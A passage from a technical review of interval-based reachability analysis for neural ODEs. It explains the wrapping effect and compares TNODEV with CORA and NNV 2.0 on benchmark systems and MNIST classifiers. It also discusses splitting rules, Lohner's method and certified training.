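| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.31 | 2.59 |
| 0.785 (quarter turn) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 4.45 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 6.69 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 1.15 | 44.7 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 178 million |

At time 1, the computed box has 55 times the area of the true set. The tilt of the final set accounts for a factor of only 1.76, and continuous boxing for the remaining factor of 31. After the quarter turn, a box could represent the true set exactly, but the embedding cannot recover the precision it has already lost.

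The Jacobian entries are all constants, so uncertainty about their signs does not cause the loss. The decomposition function is already the tightest possible for this system, so no other choice would give smaller boxes. The growth-bound method in TIRA gives the same widths because it also replaces the off-diagonal entries with their absolute values. Coogan describes the same problem in discrete time, where the tightest decomposition function gives the smallest possible box after one step but generally not after several.

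Revol shows the same mechanism in a digital filter whose next output is 1.8 times the last output minus 0.9 times the one before, plus a term for an uncertain input. In simulations, the output settles near 14. With interval arithmetic, the width of the interval containing the output grows from 0.1 after the first step to 117 after ten steps and about 10³³ after a hundred.

If a matrix A advances the filter by one step, the same step multiplies the box's widths by |A|, the matrix of absolute values of A's entries. The long-run growth per step is the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue. It is 0.95 for A, so the effect of the initial uncertainty on the true output fades, but 2.21 for |A|, so the box's widths keep growing. On systems where the spectral radius of |A| is also below 1, the widths settle at values that do not depend on the initial box.

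### What uncertain signs add

In a nonlinear system, the shifts in the decomposition function also add to the widths. The next table shows how much this can matter in Coogan's earlier example, x₁' = x₂² + 2 and x₂' = x₁, where both variables start in intervals of width 1. It gives the width of x₁ after 0.25 time units, calculated with three decomposition functions.

| Decomposition function | Final width of x₁ |
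|---|---|
| Tightest possible | 1.09 |
| From Jacobian bounds for x₂ between −0.8 and 0.8 | 1.9 |
| From Jacobian bounds for x₂ between −5 and 5 | 7.8 |

Every row uses the same dynamics and initial box. Nearly all of the excess in the last row arises because the tool bounded the Jacobian over too large a region.

Because TNODEV bounds the Jacobian over the whole tube, an entry that becomes negative only near the end of the run can require a shift from the start. Larger initial sets and longer horizons widen the tube, which tends to widen the Jacobian bounds and increase the shifts. A tighter tube or a smaller initial set can reduce this loss, whereas the linear spiral's box grows by the same factor however small the initial square is.

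### When boxes stay tight

Monotone systems lose nothing relative to the smallest box, because their off-diagonal Jacobian entries are all zero or positive and taking absolute values changes nothing. The first of these two linear systems is monotone and the second is not:

| System | True effect on a square | Growth of the smallest box by t = 2π | Growth under mixed monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
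| x₁' = x₂, x₂' = x₁ | stretches it along one diagonal | 535 | 535 |
| x₁' = −x₂, x₂' = x₁ | turns it through a full circle | 1 | 535 |

The coefficients of the two systems have the same absolute values, and the computed widths are therefore the same. In the first system, trajectories reach those bounds, so the box is the smallest possible, although the stretched set fills very little of it.

A box can therefore be wide without being loose. Moore gives a one-variable example, the recurrence Iₙ = 1 − n·Iₙ₋₁. An interval of width 0.01 for I₀ becomes one of width 50.4 for I₇. Each step multiplies the uncertainty by n, and 0.01 · 7! = 50.4, so the interval contains no excess.

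The sign changes that TIRA searches for can make other systems monotone too. With two variables, this works only if the two off-diagonal entries do not have opposite signs. Flipping the sign of one variable flips the signs of both entries, so it can make two negative entries positive, but the spiral's entries would still have opposite signs.

In higher dimensions, the signs have to agree around every loop of influences. If every off-diagonal entry of a fully connected system had a random sign, the chance of meeting this condition would be 1 in 2 for n = 2 and 1 in 65,536 for n = 5. Training does not pick signs at random, but there is no general reason for a large network to meet the condition.

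Weak coupling also keeps the loss small. With the spiral's coefficients changed from 2 and −2 to 0.05 and −0.05, the embedding gives a width of 0.951 at time 1, compared with 0.949 for the smallest box. But many weak couplings can add up. Suppose there is no damping and each of 676 variables depends on every other one with a coefficient of 0.01 or −0.01. The widths of the embedding's box then grow at a rate of 675 · 0.01 = 6.75, which multiplies them by about 850 by time 1. If the signs are random, indirect influences largely cancel, and the smallest box is only about eight times as wide as the initial one. This fits Sayed and colleagues' explanation for the failed MNIST runs, although the ODE blocks in those runs have a different structure.

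Strong contraction keeps the absolute excess small enough for many safety checks, but it does not reduce the relative loss. For a linear system, a box with equal widths shrinks if each variable's damping exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients that link it to the others. With damping of 2.5 instead of 0.1, the width of the spiral's box falls to 0.61 at time 1. The smallest possible box is 0.11 wide, so the computed box is still 5.6 times as wide as necessary, the same ratio as with damping of 0.1.

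Boxes lose little precision over short horizons because the loss has little time to compound. At time 0.1, the box for the original spiral is 3.6% wider than the smallest one. For small t, the excess width grows roughly with t², so halving the horizon cuts it to about a quarter. Restarting the analysis from the computed box every 0.1 time units doesn't preserve this advantage, because each restart begins with the excess from the previous period.

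### What a loose box means for a verdict

A loose box is still sound, but it can leave a safe system unproven. Suppose the original spiral starts with x between 0.9 and 1.1 and y between −0.1 and 0.1, and states with x ≥ 0 are unsafe at time 1. The smallest box has x between −0.50 and −0.26, so the system is safe. The box from mixed monotonicity has x between −1.05 and 0.29, which includes unsafe states, so the check fails. No counterexample exists, so without further refinement the verdict would be UNKNOWN.

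The same box would prove safety if only states with x ≥ 0.5 were unsafe. How tight a box must be therefore depends on the safety margin, and even a slightly loose box can fail when the margin is small.

### Zonotopes accumulate error too

On the linear spiral, a zonotope loses no precision because its generators rotate and shrink with the set. On a nonlinear neural ODE, linearisation and order reduction enlarge the zonotope, and later steps carry that excess forward, so wrapping affects zonotopes too.

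Zonotope and interval methods differ in how much of the set they box at each step. In the earlier example, a square of width 0.1 makes eight 45-degree turns. If each turn adds an error box of width 0.001, a zonotope without order reduction keeps the original square intact and adds eight small rotated squares, so its bounding box ends with a width of 0.110. An interval method that boxes the whole set after each turn ends with a width of 1.64. The zonotope's advantage shrinks if the linearisation errors are large or frequent order reduction boxes a substantial part of the set.

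## What do direct comparisons of intervals, zonotopes and star sets show?

Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel compared intervals with zonotopes and star sets in two rounds of experiments. On the nonlinear spiral, which has two state variables, their interval method was at least 30 times faster than CORA's zonotopes but returned a set with 15 to 19 times the area. The results of the two methods were much closer on a system with five variables. On image classifiers with up to 1,690 variables, intervals certified about 60% of the images and star sets nearly all of them. But the ODE blocks in those classifiers are linear, so the tests do not show how the methods compare on a large nonlinear system.

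### The 2025 workshop comparison

Sayed and colleagues presented the first comparison at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2025. They computed reachable sets for the nonlinear spiral after one second and for the fixed-point attractor after two. In TIRA, they ran continuous-time and sampled-data mixed monotonicity, each in three versions. The single-step version covers the whole horizon in one computation. The incremental version divides the horizon into steps and starts each from the box the previous step returned. The third version bounds only the faces of the initial box, and they also ran CORA this way.

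The table gives area ratios, where lower values mean tighter sets, and times in seconds. For the attractor, each ratio is for a projection onto two of the five variables.

| Run | Spiral, ratio | Attractor, x₁–x₂ | x₃–x₄ | x₄–x₅ | Spiral, time | Attractor, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, full set | 1.61 | 1.33 | 1.11 | 1.13 | 19.64 | 13.22 |
| CORA, faces only | 1.15 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 1.08 | 70.83 | 109.1 |
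| NNV 2.0, full set | 1.71 | 2.52 | 8.74 | 2.43 | 17.25 | 11.98 |
| Continuous-time, single-step | 24.59 | 2.29 | 2.30 | 1.79 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Continuous-time, incremental | 24.59 | 2.29 | 2.30 | 1.79 | 63.13 | 25.41 |
| Continuous-time, faces only | 12.05 | 2.29 | 2.30 | 1.79 | 2.84 | 7.06 |
| Sampled-data, single-step | 12.14 | 33.57 | 40.67 | 8.05 | 0.95 | 1.34 |
| Sampled-data, incremental | 23.24 | 18.92 | 43.64 | 5.50 | 111.16 | 48.06 |
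| Sampled-data, faces only | 12.14 | 33.57 | 40.67 | 8.05 | 4.35 | 12.76 |

On the spiral, the single-step continuous-time box has 15 times the area of CORA's full-set result. On the attractor, the box has only 1.6 to 2.1 times the area of CORA's result and is smaller than NNV 2.0's set in all three projections.

Running continuous-time mixed monotonicity incrementally, which was supposed to tighten the boxes, took 96 times as long on the spiral as the single-step version and returned a box of the same size. The incremental version was also slower than CORA's full-set run on both systems. The embedding already keeps the set in a box at every moment, so restarting it from the current box changes nothing unless the shorter steps give tighter Jacobian bounds. Tighter bounds would not help on the attractor, because its off-diagonal Jacobian entries never change sign. On the spiral, the unchanged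 box size suggests that uncertain signs add little to its size, and that nearly all the excess comes from wrapping. But the size may also be unchanged because the incremental run reused the Jacobian bounds for the whole horizon.

Sampled-data mixed monotonicity halved the area on the spiral, but on the attractor its single-step boxes had 4 to 18 times the area of the continuous-time boxes. Its sensitivity bounds on the attractor must therefore have been too loose to determine the sign of every sensitivity.

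### Which runs the headline speed-ups compare

On their poster, Sayed and colleagues say that CORA takes about 25 times as long as the single-step continuous-time method on the spiral and about 131 times as long on the attractor. The next table compares the speed-ups on the slides and poster with those calculated from the measured times, using the full initial set for every tool.

| Comparison with the single-step method | Stated speed-up | Speed-up from full-set times |
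|---|---|---|
| Spiral, CORA | 25 | 30 |
| Spiral, NNV 2.0 | 6 | 26 |
| Attractor, CORA | 131 | 16 |
| Attractor, NNV 2.0 | 14 | 14 |

The figure of 131 is the ratio of the 109.1 seconds for CORA's faces-only run to the 0.83 seconds for the single-step run. In the faces-only run, CORA had to bound ten faces, and the resulting set was slightly tighter. A user who wants a quick answer from CORA would choose the full-set run, which took 13.22 seconds.

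The poster's two spiral figures instead understate how fast the single-step method was, especially relative to NNV 2.0. They match the 2.84 seconds of the interval method's faces-only run, since 70.83/2.84 is about 25 and 17.25/2.84 is about 6. With the full-set times, intervals are 14 to 30 times faster on both systems, and the attractor no longer stands out.

### What a ratio of 0.99 implies

In the x₃–x₄ projection of the attractor, CORA's faces-only run has an area ratio of 0.99, which is impossible for a sound set if the reference area is exact. The slides do not define the reference area, but it may be based on the sampled trajectory end points shown in their plots.

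Too few samples would not explain a value below 1, because samples usually span less than the exact area, which raises the ratios. But a sound set can easily have a ratio below 1 if the reference is the smallest box around the samples. The diamond from the rotation example would have a ratio of 0.5, because it fills half of its box. The other possibility is that the CORA set misses some reachable states, although a 1% difference in area could also come from how the area was computed.

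If the reference is a box, the ratios mean different things for the two methods. An interval result of 2.30 would have 2.3 times the area of the best box, while CORA's 1.11 would understate the excess area of a tilted zonotope. On the spiral, the factor of 15 between 24.59 and 1.61 is more reliable than either ratio alone, because the reference area cancels out.

### The 2026 comparison with TNODEV

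In the TNODEV paper, Sayed and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same two systems with newer software. They replaced the area ratios with the geometric mean width μ, which covers all variables at once and can be computed without a reference set. The last column of the table gives the volume ratio (area ratio for the spiral), which is the ratio of two widths raised to the power n.

| System | Tool and representation | μ | Time (s) | Volume relative to CORA |
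|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral, n = 2 | TNODEV, intervals | 2.031 | 0.30 | 18.9 |
| Spiral, n = 2 | NNV 2.0, star set | 0.507 | 4.20 | 1.2 |
| Spiral, n = 2 | CORA, zonotopes | 0.467 | 24.99 | 1 |
| Attractor, n = 5 | TNODEV, intervals | 0.030 | 0.32 | 4.7 |
| Attractor, n = 5 | NNV 2.0, star set | 0.040 | 2.16 | 20 |
| Attractor, n = 5 | CORA, zonotopes | 0.022 | 12.34 | 1 |

Sayed and colleagues conclude that TNODEV's sets are "a bit looser" than those of the other tools, but on the spiral, its box has 19 times the area of CORA's zonotope. On the attractor, they describe CORA's set as 1.4 times tighter, which corresponds to a factor of about 4.7 in volume. This factor could be anywhere from 3.9 to 5.7 because the published widths have only two significant digits.

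The attractor is easier for intervals because its reachable set is closer to an axis-aligned box. In TNODEV's safety tests, the initial boxes are 0.4 wide in each variable for the spiral and 0.02 for the attractor. If the comparison used the same boxes, the interval method multiplied μ by about 5 on the spiral and by 1.5 on the attractor.

### How the size measure affects the ranking

μ measures a star set by the smallest box around it, so the order of the two closest tools on the spiral is uncertain. The box around the star set has an area of 0.257, and CORA's zonotope has an area of 0.218. The star set itself could well be smaller than the zonotope, since this would only require that it fill less than 85% of its box.

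The interval result remains the largest on the spiral however the star set is measured. But the box shape does not cause most of the loss, because the box around NNV 2.0's star set is also a valid interval enclosure and has a sixteenth of the area of TNODEV's box. A user who needs only lower and upper bounds can therefore propagate a more flexible set and enclose it in a box only at the end.

On the attractor, comparing the volumes of the sets themselves, rather than of the boxes around them, could reverse the ranking. TNODEV's box has about 24% of the volume of the box around the star set, so the star set is smaller than the interval result if it fills less than 24% of its box. This is possible in five dimensions, since even a four-dimensional cube can fill as little as a sixteenth of its box when rotated.

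The relevant measure depends on the safety check. TNODEV's specification for the attractor sets separate limits for each variable, so only the bounding box matters. By that measure, intervals did better than NNV 2.0, at least on average over the five variables. The star set might still have been better for a check on a weighted sum of several variables, which μ does not measure.

### Two tools with the same engine

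NNV 2.0 and CORA both propagate zonotopes on these two nonlinear systems, because NNV 2.0 uses CORA to handle nonlinear equations (VeriVITAL, *Neural ODEs*, NNV documentation). The results are therefore not really a comparison of star sets with zonotopes.

Differences between NNV 2.0 and CORA must come largely from settings, conversions and how size is measured. NNV 2.0 was only about 10% to 15% faster than CORA in the workshop study, but almost six times faster on both systems in the TNODEV comparison. NNV 2.0's large excess on the attractor, including the ratio of 8.74 in one projection, is therefore not evidence that star sets suit this system badly.

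This affects the speed-ups too. TNODEV was 83 times faster than CORA on the spiral but 14 times faster than NNV 2.0, which used the same engine and returned a set of nearly the same size. The smaller factor is a better estimate of how much speed a user would gain from intervals. Even that factor may be too high, because TNODEV's time may not include computing the first tube.

The TNODEV comparison reports only one computation time and one set size per tool for each system. Running CORA with several time step sizes and zonotope orders would show how quickly it could produce a set that is still tighter than the interval result. Without such tests, the results show that the interval method is fast, but not how much precision a zonotope method would lose if it had to finish in the same time.

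### Certifying fifty images of digits

Sayed and colleagues also compared TNODEV with NNV 2.0 on the two MNIST classifiers with 676 and 1,690 state variables. They took the first 50 test images and allowed each of the 784 pixels to change by up to 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 255. A tool certifies an image if it proves that no such change alters the predicted digit.

TNODEV cannot analyse the ordinary network layers around the ODE block, so NNV 2.0 does this part for it:

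1. NNV 2.0 passes the set of images through the convolutional layers, which gives a star set.
2. TNODEV extracts a lower and an upper bound for each state variable. The "LP-tight" mode solves linear programs to respect the star set's inequalities, and the "fast" mode ignores them.
3. TNODEV applies the exact solution x(t_f) = Mx(0) + c to this box and computes the smallest box around the result.
4. NNV 2.0 turns that box into a star set again and passes it through the final layer to obtain the ten scores.

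When NNV 2.0 runs alone, it keeps the original star set throughout. The table gives the results.

| State variables | Method | Images certified, out of 50 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 676 | NNV 2.0, star sets | 49 | 10.83 |
| 676 | TNODEV, LP-tight | 29 | 22.97 |
| 676 | TNODEV, fast | 29 | 2.20 |
| 1,690 | NNV 2.0, star sets | 50 | 166.4 |
| 1,690 | TNODEV, LP-tight | 30 | 35.87 |
| 1,690 | TNODEV, fast | 30 | 0.83 |

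TNODEV used the closed-form solution in step 3 because its usual method, mixed monotonicity, had certified no images when all pixels were perturbed. NNV 2.0 also uses a matrix exponential for the block, so the experiment compares boxes and star sets fairly cleanly under the same exact map. It provides no evidence that mixed monotonicity works in high dimensions.

Sayed and colleagues describe TNODEV as 5 to 200 times faster per image, which holds for the fast mode. In the LP-tight mode, TNODEV took about twice as long as NNV 2.0 on the smaller classifier, because it had to solve linear programs for the 676 state variables.

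The fast mode took 2.20 seconds per image on the smaller classifier and 0.83 on the larger one. The paper does not explain why, so these times do not show how the computing time for intervals grows with dimension. Applying the map to a box takes about 4n² multiplications, or 11 million for 1,690 variables, which a modern processor can finish in a few hundredths of a second. Most of the 0.83 seconds must go to other parts of the pipeline, such as the layers that NNV 2.0 handles. The 200-fold difference thus comes mainly from avoiding a large star set in and after the ODE block.

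### Where the missing certificates go

Sayed and colleagues trace the gap of 20 images to the linear ODE block. They find that, on representative test images, the block increases the total width of all state variables by a factor of 6.91 in the smaller classifier and 8.36 in the larger one. If all variables start equally wide, the largest row sum of |M| limits the factor by which any one of them can widen. This limit is about 10.5 for the smaller classifier and 14.1 for the larger.

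The gap arises at least partly because the box loses the dependence between the variables, which is needed to compare scores in the final layer. Widening alone does not explain the gap, because a star set that started from the same box would have exactly the same widths.

Suppose the correct label's score is 0.5 + s and another label's score is s, where s can be anything between −1 and 1. The correct label's score is always higher by 0.5. A box gives only each score's range, which is −0.5 to 1.5 for the correct label and −1 to 1 for the other. These ranges overlap, so the box can't prove that the correct label wins. The classifiers are prone to this problem because the ODE block adds combinations of only ten shared quantities to all 676 or 1,690 variables, and the box treats the resulting changes as independent.

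The two TNODEV modes certified the same number of images on each classifier. Sayed and colleagues take this as a sign that the limiting factor is the box after the block, not the information discarded before it. However, both modes already replace the star set with a box at the block's entrance. The boxes differ in tightness, but neither keeps any dependence between variables, so some of the 20 certificates could be lost at the entrance. One could test this by giving the entrance box to NNV 2.0 as a star set and propagating it exactly from there, but the paper reports no such run.

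When Sayed and colleagues doubled the perturbation to 1 on the pixel scale, TNODEV certified only one of the 50 images on either classifier. The ODE block and the final layer are affine, so doubling the widths that enter the block doubles the uncertainty in the scores, while the gap between the scores at the centre stays about the same. An image therefore stays certified only if it had at least twice the margin it needed before, and almost none of the certified images had that much.

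For NNV 2.0 at the doubled perturbation, Sayed and colleagues take the counts of 49 and 50 certified images from earlier experiments by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues rather than rerunning the tool. Small changes in software or settings are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

### What the results say about dimension

Sayed and colleagues call the interval method "particularly suited for high-dimensional, real-time, and safety-critical applications" in the abstract of the workshop study's proceedings version. Sayed makes a similar claim in the summary of his doctoral project. The two systems in the workshop study have two and five state variables.

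These systems cannot show how computation time changes with dimension either. From the spiral to the attractor, TNODEV's time rose from 0.30 to 0.32 seconds, while CORA's fell from 24.99 to 12.34 seconds. It is more plausible that the attractor is easier to enclose than that zonotopes become faster as the dimension grows. The attractor's smaller excess under intervals also suggests this. TNODEV's safety tests go up to 12 variables, but there are no CORA or NNV 2.0 runs on those systems to compare with.

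The classifiers have high-dimensional states, and intervals certified almost the same share of images with 676 state variables as with 1,690. This result is encouraging for the closed-form method, although two separately trained networks are a small sample. It does not carry over to nonlinear neural ODEs, which generally have no closed-form solution, so TNODEV would have to analyse them with mixed monotonicity. Neither study compares intervals with zonotopes or star sets on nonlinear systems with more than five state variables.

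## How can the lost precision be won back, and at what price?

Splitting the initial set into smaller boxes tightens interval bounds, but the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the state dimension n. Rotating the box with the dynamics removes much of the wrapping effect, but the computation grows as n³. Adding time steps alone often doesn't tighten the bounds. Developers can also train a network to have tight interval bounds, but this helps only if they are free to choose the network.

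### What splitting gains

A tool can split the initial set and analyse each part separately. The union of the results still contains every reachable state. In the earlier linear spiral, where both variables start in intervals of width 1, mixed monotonicity gives a box of width 6.69 at time 1, while the smallest possible box is 1.20 wide. If the tool cuts each variable's interval into k equal parts, the smallest box around all the results has width 1.20 + 5.49/k.

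| Parts per variable, k | Boxes for the spiral (n = 2) | Width at time 1 | Boxes for the same k at n = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.69 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.94 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.57 | 16.8 million |
| 8 | 64 | 1.89 | 69 billion |

Doubling k only halves the excess, because every part grows by a factor of 6.69 regardless of its size. In a nonlinear system, smaller parts also have tighter Jacobian bounds, so the excess can fall faster.

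A better bounding method sometimes tightens the result more than splitting the input set into a thousand parts. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) plots interval bounds for a function whose first output is (x₁ + x₂)², with both inputs between −1 and 1. If a tool expands the formula to x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂² and bounds each term separately, the lower bound is −2, although the true minimum is 0. The paper then divides the input square into a 32 by 32 grid of 1,024 equal parts, which raises the lower bound to −0.24. Squaring the interval for x₁ + x₂ gives the exact range, from 0 to 4, without any splitting.

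### How TNODEV decides where to split

TNODEV splits a box only if its safety check fails. It starts with a queue containing the whole initial set. For each box in the queue, it bounds the reachable set and marks the box as safe if that bound passes the check. Otherwise it halves the box along one variable and adds both halves to the queue. It returns SAFE once the queue is empty. Because the boxes are independent, several processor cores can work on them at once.

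The earlier spiral check is an example of this loop. There, x starts between 0.9 and 1.1, y starts between −0.1 and 0.1, and states with x ≥ 0 are unsafe at time 1. The system is safe, but a single call could not prove it. The table shows the results when the tool always halves the range of the widest variable, choosing x in a tie.

| Starting box | Upper bound of x at time 1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
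| whole initial set | 0.29 | halve along x |
| x from 0.9 to 1 | 0.14 | halve along y |
| x from 1 to 1.1 | 0.10 | halve along y |
| x from 0.9 to 1, y from −0.1 to 0 | −0.06 | safe |
| x from 0.9 to 1, y from 0 to 0.1 | 0.02 | halve along x |
| x from 1 to 1.1, y from −0.1 to 0 | −0.10 | safe |
| x from 1 to 1.1, y from 0 to 0.1 | −0.02 | safe |
| x from 0.9 to 0.95, y from 0 to 0.1 | −0.06 | safe |
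| x from 0.95 to 1, y from 0 to 0.1 | −0.08 | safe |

The proof takes nine calls and ends with five safe boxes. In general, a proof with L safe boxes takes 2L − 1 calls, because each failed box is split into two.

In higher dimensions, the choice of variable can decide whether the loop finishes. Sayed and colleagues compare three rules:

- The largest-width rule halves the widest variable and needs no extra computation.
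- The Jacobian-weighted rule multiplies each variable's half-width by the largest absolute value in that variable's column of the Jacobian bounds, then halves the variable with the highest product. It favours variables that strongly affect at least one rate of change, and it has to bound the Jacobian once per split.
- The finite-difference rule moves the centre of the box slightly along each variable in turn and repeats the reachability call. It halves the variable whose shift changes the total width of the result the most. This takes n extra calls per split.

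### TNODEV's verification results

Sayed and colleagues ran each rule on six problems, with limits of 5,000 iterations and 120 minutes. The table gives the number of safe boxes and the total time.

| Problem | n | Largest width | Jacobian-weighted | Finite differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spiral | 2 | 16 boxes, 6.79 s | 15 boxes, 6.50 s | UNKNOWN after 13.16 min |
| Nonlinear spiral | 2 | 3 boxes, 15.60 s | 2 boxes, 10.78 s | 6 boxes, 46.96 s |
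| Fixed-point attractor | 5 | 9 boxes, 53.78 s | 5 boxes, 34.50 s | 2 boxes, 53.78 s |
| Cruise control, linear plant | 8 | 8 boxes, 4.78 min | 4 boxes, 2.72 min | UNKNOWN after 120 min |
| Cruise control, tanh plant | 8 | 21 boxes, 20.03 min | 19 boxes, 29.61 min | UNKNOWN after 120 min |
| Cartpole | 12 | 1,019 boxes, 2.73 min | 32 boxes, 56.43 s | UNKNOWN after 54.03 min |

The splitting rule makes the clearest difference on Cartpole. All 12 variables start with the same width, so width gives no basis for the first choices. The largest-width rule needed 1,019 boxes, just under 2¹⁰, which suggests that it halved about ten variables in almost every branch. The Jacobian-weighted rule needed only 32, or 2⁵.

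The running time fell proportionally much less than the number of boxes. The Jacobian-weighted rule made 63 calls instead of 2,037 but was only 2.9 times as fast. Either a start-up time of about 53 seconds in both runs or a slow computation of the Jacobian bounds could explain this. On the cruise-control problem with the tanh plant, the same rule made four fewer calls but took almost ten minutes longer.

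The finite-difference rule verified no boxes on cartpole. Sayed and colleagues blame its extra calls and poor local choices, but its formula points to a more specific cause. In a linear system, the width of the computed box does not depend on where the initial box is centred, so every finite difference is zero apart from rounding, and the rule may keep halving the same variable. This is consistent with its failure on the linear spiral, which has only two variables. Cartpole's dynamics are almost linear over its initial set too, because the set is so small. The rule also ignores the current widths, whereas under the Jacobian-weighted rule a variable's score falls as the tool halves that variable's range.

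The cartpole proof covers only initial states within 0.0001 of a single state in every variable. The safe ranges at the end are 150 to 2,000 times as wide as the initial ones, yet the box computed without splitting the initial set did not fit inside them. If the initial set were ten times as wide in every variable and the tool still needed boxes of the same size, it could need up to 10¹² times as many.

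These results do not show that split intervals beat a single zonotope. On the nonlinear spiral and the attractor, each call in the loop took three to four seconds, about ten times as long as in the one-call comparison. Computing a new tube for each box might explain the difference. The fastest proof for the attractor took 34.50 seconds, while CORA computed its zonotope in 12.34 seconds. Sayed and colleagues do not report whether CORA's set would have passed the same check.

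In 2022, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used zonotopes to prove the cruise-control system with the tanh plant safe in about 17 minutes. TNODEV's fastest proof took 20 minutes, but its test allowed wider ranges of initial speeds. Sayed and colleagues chose the wider ranges because the original ones needed no splitting.

### Splitting during the run

TNODEV splits only the initial set, but a box may stay narrow at first and widen later. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* describes an algorithm that also splits boxes along the way. It handles a neural controller that updates its signal at fixed times. Within each control period, the algorithm treats every box as follows:

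1. It simulates the embedding system for a fraction of the period and measures how much the box has widened.
2. It extrapolates to the end of the period. If the box widens by 5% in the first tenth, the predicted factor is 1.05¹⁰, or 1.63.
3. If the predicted width exceeds a limit set by the user, it returns to the start of the period and halves the box along every variable.
4. It repeats this for the smaller boxes, up to a maximum depth.

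Bounding the network usually takes most of the time, so below a chosen depth the smaller boxes reuse the bounds of the larger box that contains them. The user can then add boxes without calling the network verifier again.

The algorithm has a bound on the error of the box. One term is the initial width times exp(ct), and other terms come from the network bounds and from disturbances. The rate c is the largest row sum of the embedding's Jacobian over all states in the region, where each row sum adds the diagonal entry to the absolute values of the other entries. For the linear spiral, c = −0.1 + 2 = 1.9, which is the growth rate found earlier. Splitting reduces the initial width. In a nonlinear system it can also reduce c, because each piece covers a smaller region. The proof assumes that the network acts continuously, as it does in a neural ODE, although the experiments update the signal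 at discrete times.

The table compares the algorithm to uniform splitting of the initial set. Size is the volume of the final bounding box for the vehicle and the area of the final set for the double integrator, a simple model of position and speed.

| System | State variables | Uniform splitting | Contraction-guided splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, fewer network bounds | 4 | 1.851 s, size 1.988 | 1.583 s, size 1.689 |
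| Vehicle, more network bounds | 4 | 4.274 s, size 0.803 | 3.332 s, size 0.787 |
| Double integrator | 2 | 1.466 s, size 0.0090 | 0.833 s, size 0.0075 |

Choosing where and when to split gave a moderate advantage in both time and size. However, each split produces 2ⁿ boxes for a system with n variables, which is 16 for the vehicle but 4,096 for a system with 12 variables. A version for larger systems would have to halve only selected variables, as TNODEV does.

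### Why more time steps need not help

In the 2025 workshop tests by Sayed and colleagues, computing the spiral's box in stages took almost 100 times as long and left its size unchanged. Restarting from the current box at each stage helps only if the tool also tightens the Jacobian bounds, and even then the gain may be small. In Coogan's example with x₁' = x₂² + 2 and x₂' = x₁, using the same Jacobian bounds for the whole run gives x₁ a final width of 1.9. Computing new bounds halfway reduces the width to 1.8, while the tightest decomposition function gives 1.09.

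More stages can make a result worse. The sampled-data method encloses the set in a box only at the end of a stage, so each extra stage adds a box and more wrapping error. On the spiral, adding stages nearly doubled the area of the box. On the attractor, however, the area fell in two of three projections, probably because shorter stages tightened the very loose sensitivity bounds.

### Turning the box with the dynamics

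In the 1980s, Rudolf Lohner developed a method that reduces wrapping by rotating the box with the set. The method represents this box as all points c + Qr, where c is the centre, r lies in an axis-aligned box and Q is an orthogonal matrix whose columns are the directions of the rotated box's sides.

A time step with matrix M moves these directions to the columns of MQ, which may no longer be perpendicular. The tool computes the QR factorisation MQ = Q′R, in which Q′ is orthogonal and R has only zeros below its diagonal. The columns of Q′ become the new directions, and the tool encloses all products Rr in a new box.

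If M is a rotation, R is the identity matrix (with suitable signs), and the box does not grow. In the earlier example, a square of width 0.1 makes eight 45-degree turns, and each turn adds an error box of width 0.001. The final width is 1.64 with upright boxes and 0.110 with Lohner's method, the same as with a zonotope without order reduction. Lohner's method would also settle the spiral check above in one computation, since it gives the exact range of x, from −0.50 to −0.26.

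The method does not help with every linear map. If the box is aligned with the axes, a shear that adds x₂ to x₁ gives R = M, so the new box is as wide as the one from ordinary interval arithmetic. Lohner's method limits this loss by sorting the columns of MQ by length before factorising the matrix.

One could instead keep the columns of MQ as the new directions, which makes the set a parallelotope (a zonotope of order 1) and represents every invertible linear map exactly. But error boxes can widen when the directions become almost parallel. After 100 such shears, the directions are (1, 0) and (100, 1), and an error box of width 0.001 becomes 0.101 wide in the first direction. With perpendicular directions, the box can widen by a factor of at most √n.

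Lohner's method stores n² numbers for Q and takes on the order of n³ multiplications per step. Both grow at the same rate as for a zonotope of fixed order, but Lohner's method doesn't need the long list of generators. A nonlinear neural ODE still needs a bound on its linearisation error in every step. For repeated steps with a constant matrix, Revol found that a method based on a singular value decomposition, which needs less computation, works well if the matrix is badly scaled. Otherwise, either plain intervals or Lohner's method did better.

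*Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2025) extends the idea to continuous time. One can write the state as x = c + Ty, where c follows a simulated trajectory and y lies in a box. If the matrix T follows T' = J(c)T, where J is the Jacobian of f, it accounts for the linear part of the motion. The box for y then grows only because of T⁻¹(J(x) − J(c))T, which is zero for a linear system and small for a small set. The embedding must also include the n² entries of T, adding 144 variables for n = 12 and 10,000 for n = 100.

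A norm ball, such as a circle or an ellipsoid, is another alternative to a box. In the linear spiral, a circle around the initial square shrinks at the same rate as the true set, and rotation does not widen it. At time 1, its diameter is 1.28, compared with widths of 1.20 for the smallest box and 6.69 for the embedding's box. Enclosing an n-dimensional cube in a ball multiplies the width by √n, but only once, at the start.

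TNODEV uses axis-aligned boxes throughout, so its experiments do not show how much a better choice of coordinates would help on neural ODEs. Sayed and colleagues plan to explore zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes for linear ODE blocks.

### Training networks that boxes fit

Certified training penalises a network for loose bounds as it learns. *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues, 2023) applies this to neural ODEs. An adaptive solver chooses each step size based on the current state, so different initial states can lead to different sequences of steps, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the integration time. The paper's framework, GAINS, allows only a discrete set of step sizes and merges sequences that reach the same time point with the same step size. It then propagates bounds through the resulting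 graph. By the paper's analysis, the running time grows linearly with the state dimension. The guarantee covers the solver's output, which can differ from the exact solution of the differential equation.

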